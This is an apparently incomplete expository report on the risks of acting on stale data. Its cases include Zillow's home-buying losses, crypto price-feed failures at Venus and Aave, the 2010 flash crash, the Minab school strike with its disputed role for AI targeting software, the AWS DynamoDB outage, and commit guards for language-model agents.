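A freshness check would have helped most with the renovation backlog. Zillow could look up how many homes were waiting for work and how many contractors were available on any day. A rule that tied new offers to current renovation capacity would have slowed its buying well before October, which would have limited the damage from every other cause.

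Checking for stale data would have partly helped Zillow deal with the slowing market. Looking up a home's details again would have found nothing wrong, but recalculating the offer just before signing, using that week's asking prices and pending sales nearby, might have revealed the slowdown some weeks before Zillow's own resales did. The forecast for the following months would still have been uncertain.

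Managers raised the bids above the algorithm's price, which is a different problem from stale data. Zillow could have compared each offer with that price on the day it made the offer, without waiting for a sale. The right safeguard would have been a limit on how far managers could depart from the algorithm's price, or a separate record of how the raised offers performed. The managers might have objected that the algorithm itself was out of date, which was true in the spring.

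Checking again before buying also does little to reveal defects that sellers conceal, such as a damp basement, because they were already there at the first check. Finding them requires a better inspection. Checking again does help when an offer stays open while prices change. If the market weakens in the meantime, the owners most likely to accept are those whose homes are now worth less than the offer, and repricing before signing would remove their advantage.

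### Language-model agents and changed rules

An agent that chooses its own actions can also detect a regime change by trying something it has stopped trying. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and people on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. When the average payoffs stayed the same, models that reasoned before answering explored about as much as people did. When the payoffs changed over time, the models struggled to adapt as well as people did and were worse at deliberately trying the options they knew least about, though in some of these settings they still lost no more than people did.

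Trying a neglected option is one way to check whether the old estimate of its payoff has gone stale. A house buyer could buy a few homes at lower or higher prices to see how sellers respond. This experiment is harder for a house buyer than for a gambler because the payoff takes months to arrive.

Trading is a more realistic test. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model trading strategies on more than 100 shares over two decades. Earlier studies, mostly covering short periods and few shares, had reported advantages that largely disappeared in this longer and broader test. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose, so they earned less than holding shares would have, and too bold when markets fell, so they lost heavily. The models had probably read about many of those years in training, which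 should have made the test easier, as Qian and colleagues' work on remembered outcomes suggests. Both studies used models that newer ones have replaced, so they are weak evidence about what current agents would do.

An agent may not need to detect drift by its own judgement. CUSUM takes one line of arithmetic per outcome, so a harness could easily run it on the agent's forecasts. The harness would have to save each forecast and the date its outcome is due before the outcome is known. It could then also limit how much the agent commits while results are outstanding, for example to 2,000 unsold homes at a time. Such a limit works even if the detector misses the change, though it also restricts growth when the model is right.

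## Automated lending and trading when a price feed lags

Zillow learned whether it had paid too much for a home only when the home sold, months later. Programs that lend or trade financial assets get new prices within minutes or milliseconds, but they act on those prices without human review. If a price feed stops or goes wrong, these programs can lose millions before anyone notices. Their designers have to decide in advance whether a program that can't trust the latest price should stop, continue with an earlier price, or use another source.

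### How a price feed updates

Venus and Aave are lending programs that run on blockchains, public ledgers maintained by many computers. A borrower deposits collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral's price falls too far, the program lets anyone repay part of the loan in exchange for collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. This protects the depositors whose money the program lends, as long as the program's price for the collateral is accurate.

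The program can read only what is on the ledger, so it needs a price feed, also called an oracle. Chainlink, a major supplier, has groups of computers collect prices from several markets and write a combined price to the ledger. Each write costs a fee, so a feed usually writes a new price only in two situations:

- The price has moved by more than a set percentage since the last write. This percentage is the deviation threshold. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian* (2025) mentions a threshold of 0.5% for one token.
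- A maximum interval has passed, which might be an hour or a day, even if the price has hardly moved.

Each price has a timestamp, so a lender can refuse any price that fails this test:

current time − time of last update ≤ maximum interval + a short allowance

The test takes about one line of code, so c in the decision rule is close to zero, but it can't react before the interval has passed. Until then, a silent feed could mean that the price is steady or that the feed has stopped.

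### Venus and the frozen LUNA price

The cryptocurrency LUNA collapsed in May 2022. Venus Protocol reports that Chainlink's LUNA feed stopped at $0.107 at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May. AMBCrypto's *Chainlink* quotes Chainlink as saying that the fall had triggered a "minimum value circuit breaker", a floor built into the feed. Venus kept lending against LUNA at the old price. Its team noticed the difference between the feed and the market four hours later, when LUNA was trading at about $0.01, and paused the whole program at about 15:15.

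By then, anyone could buy LUNA for a cent, deposit it at a value of 10.7 cents, borrow something else against it and never repay. In its first statement, reproduced in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*, Venus said two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million. The deposit was worth over $24 million at the frozen price and $2.3 million at the market price. Liquidation didn't protect Venus, because the loans appeared to have plenty of collateral at the frozen price. Venus later listed three accounts and put the shortfall at about $14.2 million.

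The borrowers took out about 55% of the deposit's recorded value, so the trade was profitable only once LUNA's market price fell below about 5.9 cents. If LUNA fell at a steady percentage rate over those four hours, it passed that point about an hour after the feed stopped. In that case, a one-hour age limit would have blocked use of the price just as the trade became profitable, nearly five hours before the pause. A one-day limit would not have prevented any of the borrowing.

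A lender could react sooner by watching how often updates arrive. At that rate of decline, a feed with a 0.5% threshold would have written a new price about every 30 seconds, so ten minutes without an update would already have been a strong sign of a fault.

Venus promised to add an alert for feeds that stop updating and for large price gaps, a fallback feed, and a way to pause a single market. It also had a $15 million risk fund to cover the shortfall. A smaller lender, Blizz Finance, lost about $8.3 million to the same frozen price. It had no reserves and did not plan to resume, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*.

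Prices moved during the pause, so restarting with current prices could have immediately liquidated some of Venus's other borrowers. According to Venus Protocol's *Venus Luna Incident update 3*, Venus restarted with all its price feeds turned off, which let people deposit and repay but not borrow or liquidate. It gave borrowers 12 hours to repay before it restored most of the feeds.

### A new timestamp on an old value

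An age test works only if the timestamp is accurate for the data it describes. Aave limits how fast the recorded price of some interest-earning tokens can rise, to guard against falsely high prices. It calculates the limit by taking a stored exchange rate and adding the growth allowed since that rate's timestamp. According to Value the Markets' *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*, a separate rule kept the stored rate from catching up with the market, so the rate and its timestamp no longer matched.

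Suppose a token's rate was 1.00 a year ago and is 1.05 now, and the system caps growth at 10% a year. With the right timestamp, the limit is 1.10 and has no effect. If the year-old rate has a timestamp from last week, the limit is about 1.002, and the system values the token almost 5% too low. Aave's mismatch, which an age test would not have detected, led to the wrongful liquidation of about $26 million of collateral across 34 accounts.

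### The pauses of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated it together. Gregg Berman, a senior adviser at the SEC, described the agency's part in that work in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010).

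At 2:32 p.m. a large investor's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program had no limit on price or speed. By about 2:45, offers to buy had dropped from about 100,000 contracts that morning to about 1,000, and the price had fallen 5% in five minutes. A firm that watched only the offers closest to the current price would have had little warning, because these stayed steady for most of the afternoon.

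The fall then spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell cut back or stopped, partly because they had reached their own loss and risk limits. They also couldn't tell whether prices were really moving that fast or their data was faulty. They couldn't trade on faulty data, and they might not have wanted to trade even if the data was right.

The public feed of share quotes was running late, but Berman says this mattered little for trading individual shares, because most of these firms took prices directly from the exchanges. So stale data was probably a minor cause of the withdrawal. Doubt about the data did more harm, even among firms whose data was current.

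Pausing was sensible for a single firm, which gave up a few minutes' profit to avoid a possibly ruinous mistake. But each firm that paused left fewer buyers, so the next sale moved the price further and pushed more firms past their limits.

Suppose ten firms are buying a share. A wave of selling lowers its price by one percentage point when all ten are active and by two points when five are, in inverse proportion to the number active. The most cautious firm pauses after a total fall of one point, the next after two, and so on up to the boldest, which pauses after ten. Seven equal waves of selling would lower the price by 7 points if no firm paused. With the pauses, they lower it by 14 points and no buyers are left.

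Something similar happened to Procter & Gamble, whose shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, then rose more than 25% in the next five minutes. Berman was struck that nobody in the market would put up about $25 million to buy them at a 23% discount. Hundreds of other shares and funds fell even further, some to a penny or less.

The cost fell largely on people whose orders reached the market after buyers had withdrawn. Exchanges later cancelled trades priced at least 60% above or below the levels just before the crash, but anyone who sold Procter & Gamble at its low had to accept the loss. In the decision rule, B includes only the benefit that the agent itself gives up by stopping, not what other people lose, so a firm that follows the rule will pause more readily than is good for the market.

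Berman compares the firms' separate pauses to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, when everyone could see if they all did the same. A shared pause worked better that afternoon. The E-Mini's exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28, and the contract's price soon began to recover. The SEC then approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share on every exchange if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges later replaced this with price bands, which block trades too far from recent prices but let trading continue within them.

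### USDe and a fresh price that misled

USDe is a stablecoin, a token meant to stay at a fixed value, here one dollar. Its issuer, Ethena, backs it with other stablecoins and cryptocurrency, and bets against the cryptocurrency in the futures market to offset changes in its price. On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices plunged after President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports that a record $19 billion in leveraged positions was wiped out that day.

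USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. The Binance price was current, since people had just traded at it. But few buyers were left there, and LlamaRisk's *When Pricing Breaks* (2025) concludes that Binance was valuing its customers' collateral largely by its own market. Each forced sale lowered the price that Binance used to decide whom to liquidate next.

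Binance paid $283 million to users hurt by the fall of USDe and two other tokens, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*. Binance denies that these mispricings caused the wider crash. MEXC reports that Binance's review found they lasted from 21:36 to 22:15 UTC, after most of the liquidations. New York Fed economists argue in Liberty Street Economics' *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026) that USDe still made the crash worse, because investors' rush to cash it in added to the selling of ether, a cryptocurrency that backs it.

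Aave's price for USDe did not reflect the fall because Aave used the market price of USDT, the largest stablecoin, instead. LlamaRisk, which advises Aave and sits on Ethena's risk committee, says this prevented what could have been billions of dollars of wrongful liquidations.

Using the Binance price could have harmed Aave as well as its borrowers. Suppose someone had borrowed $90 against $100 of USDe. At Binance's price of 65 cents, the collateral would appear to be worth $65, so a liquidator would repay at most $65 of the loan, take all the USDe and later sell it for about $100. The borrower would lose $10 and Aave would be left with $25 of unpaid debt.

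Ignoring the newest price made sense here because Ethena was still exchanging USDe for other stablecoins at a dollar, less a 0.1% fee, which was better evidence of what USDe was worth. In the seven hours after the crash, traders moved about $894 million of USDe from Binance to Ethena to make this exchange.

A second source would have worked almost as well. Chainlink's USDe feed, which combines prices from several markets, was never off by more than 0.65%, and LlamaRisk thinks Aave would most likely have been safe with it. Some borrowers might still have been liquidated. In the discussion of LlamaRisk's later proposal, one user described keeping positions between 0.05% and 0.3% above the point of liquidation, so a 0.65% fall in the price of their collateral would have been enough to liquidate them.

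### If the fall is real

A fixed price is dangerous because Aave would keep valuing USDe at about a dollar even in a real collapse. People could then buy USDe cheaply, deposit it, borrow up to 94 cents against each token and never repay, as the borrowers did at Venus. This would be profitable once USDe fell below 94 cents, so a lender that offers larger loans against collateral has less room for error in its price.

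LlamaRisk calculated that people could take out about $5.5 billion of new loans in this way before reaching Aave's deposit limits. It counted all of this as potential bad debt, which assumes the collateral would be worthless. If the collateral were worth 65 cents on the dollar, the loss would be about $1.6 billion, again excluding existing loans. Several people had to agree and sign a transaction to stop new borrowing, and the delay at Venus shows how much can happen before people act.

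LlamaRisk proposed an automatic freeze that would stop new borrowing against USDe but still allow repayments and liquidations. The freeze would start if Ethena's redemptions ran short, if the stablecoins behind USDe lost value, or if a reserve report showed a shortfall. Ethena published these reports only weekly, so a shortfall could go unreported for days.

LlamaRisk also wanted Aave to move gradually to the market price of USDe if redemptions faltered. Each update would move the recorded price 5% to 10% of the way towards the market price. With a 10% step, a single false reading of 65 cents would lower the recorded price from $1 to only 96.5 cents. If the market price stayed at 65 cents, the recorded price would fall below 94 cents at the second update.

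Chaos Labs, another of Aave's risk advisers, objected that redemptions are most likely to falter when an exchange fails, which is also when market prices are least reliable. A delayed payout doesn't mean the money is gone. In February 2025, after a theft at the exchange Bybit, Chainlink's USDe price fell to $0.977 although, by Chaos Labs's account, USDe was still fully backed. Chaos Labs preferred to freeze the market, wait until any loss was known and redeem the collateral directly with Ethena.

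This is a good argument against switching prices automatically, but a weaker one against the freeze, which Chaos Labs's own plan includes. A needless freeze temporarily inconveniences new borrowers, but a missed collapse could bankrupt the lender. Chaos Labs also had an interest in the outcome, because the proposal overlapped with its own work for Aave.

Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* objects to fixed prices altogether. It argues that if nobody is bidding, the lower price is the real one, and that traders accepted that risk when they borrowed. A fixed price protects them by moving the risk to the lender, so "you're choosing which tail risk to accept". Binance's fix, which added the redemption price and a minimum price to its formula for USDe, involves a similar choice. LUNA's feed also had a minimum price, and it froze at that price.

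### Who pays for each choice

| Response to a doubtful price | When it works | What can go wrong | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | Nobody knows the right price | Borrowers can't repay, or sellers find no buyers | Borrowers and sellers |
| Keep the last price or a fixed one | The new price is false | People borrow more than their collateral is worth | Depositors and the reserve fund |
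| Use a second source | Only one source has failed | The second source is wrong too | Borrowers if the price is too low, depositors if it is too high |

A second price source helps only if it is independent of the first. According to LlamaRisk, the exchanges Bybit and MEXC included Binance's price in their own calculations, so Binance's error spread to them.

Who pays for the losses can also remain in dispute after the event. Some Venus users lost money in October 2025 when WBETH, another of the mispriced tokens, fell. According to Venus Protocol's *Compensation to Venus Users for WBETH Depegging*, the company behind Venus said its risk fund would repay them, then apologised because only a community vote can release that money.

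A lender should nearly always allow repayments and extra collateral, because both reduce its risk at any price. New loans are dangerous when the recorded price is too high, and liquidations when it is too low. A lender with two independent prices could therefore lend against the lower one and liquidate only when the higher one also justifies it.

With LUNA, this rule would have limited new loans to about half a cent per token, making the trade pointless. With USDe, it would have cut new lending on 10 October without affecting existing borrowers. The rule would work badly in a real collapse if the higher price was fixed or frozen, because the lender would then never liquidate existing loans. An age limit would remove a frozen price but not a fixed one, so someone would still have to decide when a token is no longer worth its fixed price.

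## The Minab school strike: warnings of old data that were bypassed

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. US forces were attacking the naval base next door that morning. The building had once belonged to the base, and the American target database apparently still listed it that way, although it had been a school for about a decade. Unlike the loans in the previous section, which programs made using old prices and without human review, this strike had human approval. CNN reports that senior commanders had warnings that the data was old.

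### The deaths and the unpublished investigation

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). In April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official count from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and puts the total at no more than 168. The highest count, also from Iranian state media, is 168 children and 14 adults, but it may count some people twice, since 168 was earlier the total for everyone.

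Strong evidence suggests that the US carried out the strike. The Post reports that the military's own first findings indicated an American strike. Eight weapons experts told the paper that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. The US government had not directly accepted blame by July, and President Trump said in late June that he didn't think "it was us", according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

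On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Defense Department would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA (2026). A general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, led the investigation and submitted findings in April. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, by Cohen for CNN, reported that Central Command was still holding the findings in July. A US official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years.

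Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg story from 15 October. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, and the report could still contradict them.

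### How the record went out of date

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. For the Minab building, that was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, a person familiar with the process told the Post. Meanwhile, evidence that the building had changed kept accumulating:

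- Between 2015 and early 2016, a wall and separate entrances divided the school from the base, according to the Post's analysis of satellite images.
- By 2017, Google Earth showed an outdoor play area.
- In 2019 or thereabouts, an intelligence analyst identified the building as a school. A US official told the Associated Press that this discovery did not reach enough of the other staffs and agencies.
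- On 1 December 2025, a satellite photographed people in front of the school and fresh paint on its walls and grounds, as Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) shows.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, identifies two main failures: the analyst's missed note and systems that didn't communicate. The analyst had recorded the change in one system, while the people who developed targets relied on another.

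The contents of the target entry are less certain. One person told the Post that the military had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. If the building was never a factory, that part of the entry was wrong from the start rather than stale. Most accounts say the entry treated the building as part of the base, which it once was.

In CNN's July reporting, three unnamed sources said that senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. Two of the sources said that commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency",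 in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

### What a warning can fix

If these accounts are right, nobody updated the entry, the analyst's correction never reached it, and commanders could skip the prompt to check.

A freshness warning needs only the date of the last evidence, so it can flag an outdated entry even if nobody has noticed a change. Anyone who followed the warning and studied recent images could have found the school without seeing the analyst's lost correction. They would have had to look carefully, though, because the school and the base still shared an outer wall, according to the Associated Press's assessment, and someone glancing at the images might have mistaken them for one site.

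An analyst's correction is still more useful than a warning about an entry's age. Age raises p, the chance of a change, for every old entry, while the analyst's note concerned one building. If most entries in a database are years old, most will carry a warning, and staff won't know which to check first. The public doesn't know how many Iranian targets carried such a warning. A database could handle corrections better by suspending an entry as soon as an analyst disputes it, as one of the memory systems described earlier marks a fact as disputed until a later check settles it. Analysts would sometimes be wrong, and the military would then have to leave a real target alone until someone resolved the dispute.

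Repeated approvals may have hidden the age of the data. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns. If reviewers only reread the same record, s was zero, and each approval may have made the data seem newer than it was, as the mismatched timestamp did in the Aave case. A database should store the date of the newest evidence separately from the date of the last approval, and base its warnings on the evidence date.

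Better warnings would not have stopped commanders from overriding them, because a warning leaves the decision to the person who receives it, unlike a guard that blocks the action. The military could make overrides harder by requiring a written reason or the agreement of an officer who isn't responsible for filling the target list. Either requirement would delay each override slightly and add a good deal of accountability.

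Corrections may have failed to spread after the strike as well. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although this information could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes in the strikes they were still launching. After a strike this important, analysts normally review all the relevant images and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered this review. A US official said the independent investigation was supposed to replace it, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead at once.

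### Was there time to check?

There is a serious argument for speed at the start of a war. Commanders want to hit as many targets as possible before the enemy can respond, and a missile launcher may have moved by the next day. Skipping every target with old data might have left many real threats untouched.

This argument is much weaker for buildings, because they don't move. Commanders could have moved any building with an unresolved warning to a later day's list. The check would then have delayed some strikes by a few days without delaying the war.

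Checking the old entries would probably have been manageable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has 1,000 buildings with old entries, one of which has become a crowded school, and that a careful look at recent images has a 90% chance of revealing the school and preventing a strike on it. Fifty analysts could check the whole list in two ten-hour shifts if each building took an hour, or in 20 days if each took a full day. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had been developing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades, so there was probably time for either.

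The analysts may still have been short of time. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the person familiar with the targeting process thought the volume could have overwhelmed the staff. That would be a reason to first check buildings whose use can easily change or that stand next to homes and schools, but not to treat unchecked entries as checked.

The decision rule also gives the right answer only if L, the loss from a mistake, includes the people who would die. An officer under pressure to supply targets immediately feels the burden of checking, while strangers suffer the loss. Some institutions therefore employ staff whose job is to consider that loss. The Pentagon had such a programme from 2022, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump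 administration ended it in 2025. Hegseth also shrank an office that had been updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of such changes.

The cuts can't be the whole explanation. The analyst's correction went missing around 2019, three years before the programme began, and the entry apparently stayed wrong throughout the programme's three years. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office from 2024, says it was well known there that the no-strike list was out of date. A fully staffed office might have found the school while preparing for the war, but nobody can be sure.

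### The disputed role of AI

Bloomberg reported in October that investigators blamed an overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and out-of-date images. If that is accurate, it is the most direct official criticism of AI's role so far. But without the investigation's own report, it is hard to tell what "overreliance" means. It could mean that software proposed the building as a target, or that officers trusted the software's ranking of an entry people had written years earlier.

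The software, Palantir's Maven, combines surveillance and intelligence data for commanders. The US version partly runs on Anthropic's language model Claude. The Post reports that during the planning, Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets within Maven on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post.

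Officials told the Times in March that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The former senior defence official also cautioned against blaming AI, and said he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people always make the final decision on what to shoot. These statements came within two weeks of the strike, long before the investigation was finished, and some of the speakers had an interest in defending the system.

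Nobody has publicly confirmed whether Maven or Claude selected or ranked the school, whether either displayed the warnings about old data, or who approved the target. The entry became outdated and the correction was lost years before the war, so AI can't have caused either problem, but it could have made them more dangerous. Cooper said that AI tools can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. If a target list grows that much faster without a matching increase in checking, each entry gets less attention. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI in warfare, told the Post that supplying a model with current and accurate data is the biggest challenge.

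### The duty to verify a target

The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applies this duty to Minab and concludes that the United States clearly did not take all feasible precautions. Sarah Yager, the organization's Washington director, said that the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", even if nobody meant to hit a school.

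The duty is stricter than the decision rule, because an attacker is not allowed to skip a feasible check just because the chance of a mistake seems low. Feasibility depends on the circumstances, and a soldier under fire may have only seconds to decide. At Minab, a check was almost certainly feasible, because the strike hit a fixed building and commercial satellite images from three months earlier showed people outside it.

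To establish a war crime, prosecutors would also have to show that someone acted deliberately or recklessly. CNN's account is relevant because an officer who knew the data was old and went ahead is closer to recklessness than one who had no reason to doubt it. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Le Poidevin (2026), in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, for Reuters. The mission identified the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. It rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. That is consistent with an outdated database entry, which would have led the military to aim at the school itself. The mission also judged that leaving the database out of date was worse than simple negligence.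 The State Department rejected the report as lacking credibility.

Human Rights Watch wants Congress to hold a hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants, including AI's role. It says the military should never choose targets solely on the recommendation of an automated system.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The United States had made a similar mistake in May 1999, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency, which officers had mislocated using a flawed method. Reviewers didn't catch the error because the databases they checked were outdated and lacked the embassy's current address. An intelligence officer also raised doubts about the target before the attack but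 didn't manage to stop it. The defence secretary promised that the State Department would report whenever a foreign embassy moved, and that intelligence agencies would give new priority to keeping their databases current. These reports could help with embassies, but nobody has a similar duty to tell Washington when part of an Iranian base becomes a school. In July 2026, Kaine's first question to Hegseth was what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target.

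## Checks made at the moment an agent's action takes effect

The school at Minab stayed in the same place, so a check made the day before the strike would still have been accurate the next morning. Many facts change faster. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud service had a long outage after a program checked a fact but was unusually slow to act on it, and by then the fact was no longer true.

Computers use DNS, the internet's address book, to find the machines behind a name. In Amazon's Northern Virginia region, one program regularly produced new address plans for DynamoDB, a database service, and three copies of a second program applied them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that each copy checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy passed this check and was then delayed. Meanwhile, another copy applied a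 much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy overwrote the newest plan with its own, which the clean-up then deleted because it was old. As a result, computers could no longer find the machines behind DynamoDB's main address. New connections failed for almost three hours, and services that depend on DynamoDB had problems until the next afternoon.

Each update ran as a transaction, a group of database steps that take effect together or not at all. This kept two copies from mixing up their changes, but the check of the plan's age ran outside the transaction. Checking the age inside it would have stopped the old plan.

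### How long the gap lasts

In a language-model agent, much of the gap between checking data and acting on it is the model's processing time. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and action when Claude Opus 4.6 worked on ten desktop tasks. A price that changes every ten seconds on average has a 48% chance of changing in that time. If an agent has to wait for a manager's approval, the gap may last hours.

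*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 simulated tasks, in areas such as banking and travel, that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early step read data, such as a calendar, and a later step assumed it had not changed. This does no harm unless the data changes between the two steps. When the researchers ran the tasks with GPT-4o, an older model, they counted the problem in 12% of runs.

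Rewriting the user's request to encourage fresh checks barely helped. The agent's plans left a gap between reading and acting in 55 tasks before the rewriting and 53 after. Joining the two steps into one tool worked better because the model no longer reasoned between them. In tests with the messaging app Slack, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. For the price that changes every ten seconds, the chance of a change during the gap falls from 16% to 0.7%. Some risk remains because the joined tool still reads before it writes.

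### Testing and writing in one step

Database designers have long faced the same problem, because many people use a database at once. One remedy is a lock, which keeps everyone else from changing a record until its holder has finished. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed working without locks, on the assumption that conflicts are rare. Their transactions have up to three phases:

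1. In the read phase, the transaction reads whatever it needs and prepares its changes on private copies. Reading needs no restriction because it can't damage the data.
2. In the validation phase, the database tests whether other transactions have interfered with what this one read.
3. If the test passes, the write phase makes the changes public. Otherwise the transaction starts again.

Agents have even more reason to avoid long locks. If an agent locked a customer's record while it waited for a manager, nobody else could update it. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, add that an agent may combine facts from several databases, documents and outside services, so holding one transaction open would not protect all of them.

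Many web services offer the same kind of test through conditional requests. When a program fetches a record, the server sends a tag identifying the current version. The program returns the tag with its change, in an If-Match header, and the server makes the change only if the tag is still current. DynamoDB also supports conditional writes.

A commit guard is a check for stale data that the system runs at the moment an agent's action takes effect. If the check fails, the guard stops the action, unlike the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike. The guard's designer has to decide which changes in the data should make the check fail.

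### Three guards and one snapshot

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three answers. In its example, an agent wants to promote a data snapshot (make a saved copy the official one). The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, and policy allows the promotion. The record is at version 17 at that point, but something changes before the agent acts.

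| Change | Any-change guard: blocks if anything changed | Version guard: blocks if this record's version changed | Condition guard: blocks if the safety conditions no longer hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone updates an audit field (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone writes a note in another table (still version 17) | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

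Only the first change makes the promotion unsafe. The condition guard can distinguish it from a harmless change because it tests the specific facts that matter. In effect, the database marks the snapshot as promoted only if validation has passed, the data is intact, policy allows it and nobody has promoted it already. Otherwise, the database changes nothing.

The researchers built 16 such operations in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, including restarting a failed job, deleting a file and granting someone access. They then forced races, in which a second program changed the data between the agent's check and its write. They tested each method in 3,520 scripted trials, of which 1,600 had a harmful change, 1,600 had a harmless one and 320 had none.

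| Method | Unsafe writes (all trials) | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completion (all trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check just before writing | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The mix of trials determines several of these figures. The 1,600 harmful changes make up 45.5% of all trials, so the two methods without a guard failed in every trial with a harmful change. The version guard blocked 80% because four in five of the harmless changes were to the record itself.

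Safe completion counts a trial as a success if the data ended up correct, even if the guard blocked the agent and the second program produced the result. Counting those trials adds about 20 percentage points to each guard's figure. The agent's own action went through safely in 9% of trials with the any-change guard, 18% with the version guard and 55% with the condition guard.

Forced races also make a separate check look less effective than it usually is. In another experiment, up to 16 programs changed records at random times while the agents paused for a fraction of a second before acting. Up to 66% of attempts were unsafe without a check, compared with at most 0.2% with a separate check after the pause. The rate was so low because a record had to change in the brief time between the check and the write for an attempt to be unsafe.

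For most facts, a separate check at the last moment removes nearly all the risk. The remaining risk matters when a mistake would do serious damage, when a system acts millions of times, or when something delays the write. At Amazon, competition with other programs for the same records delayed the slow program long enough for the newer plan to arrive.

Closing the gap takes very little computing time. The condition guard took 0.19 milliseconds, about the same as an unguarded write. A transaction that locked the record, checked it and wrote to it also made no unsafe writes, and took 0.52 milliseconds. The lock is harmless because it is taken only after the agent has finished its reasoning.

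### What a needless block costs

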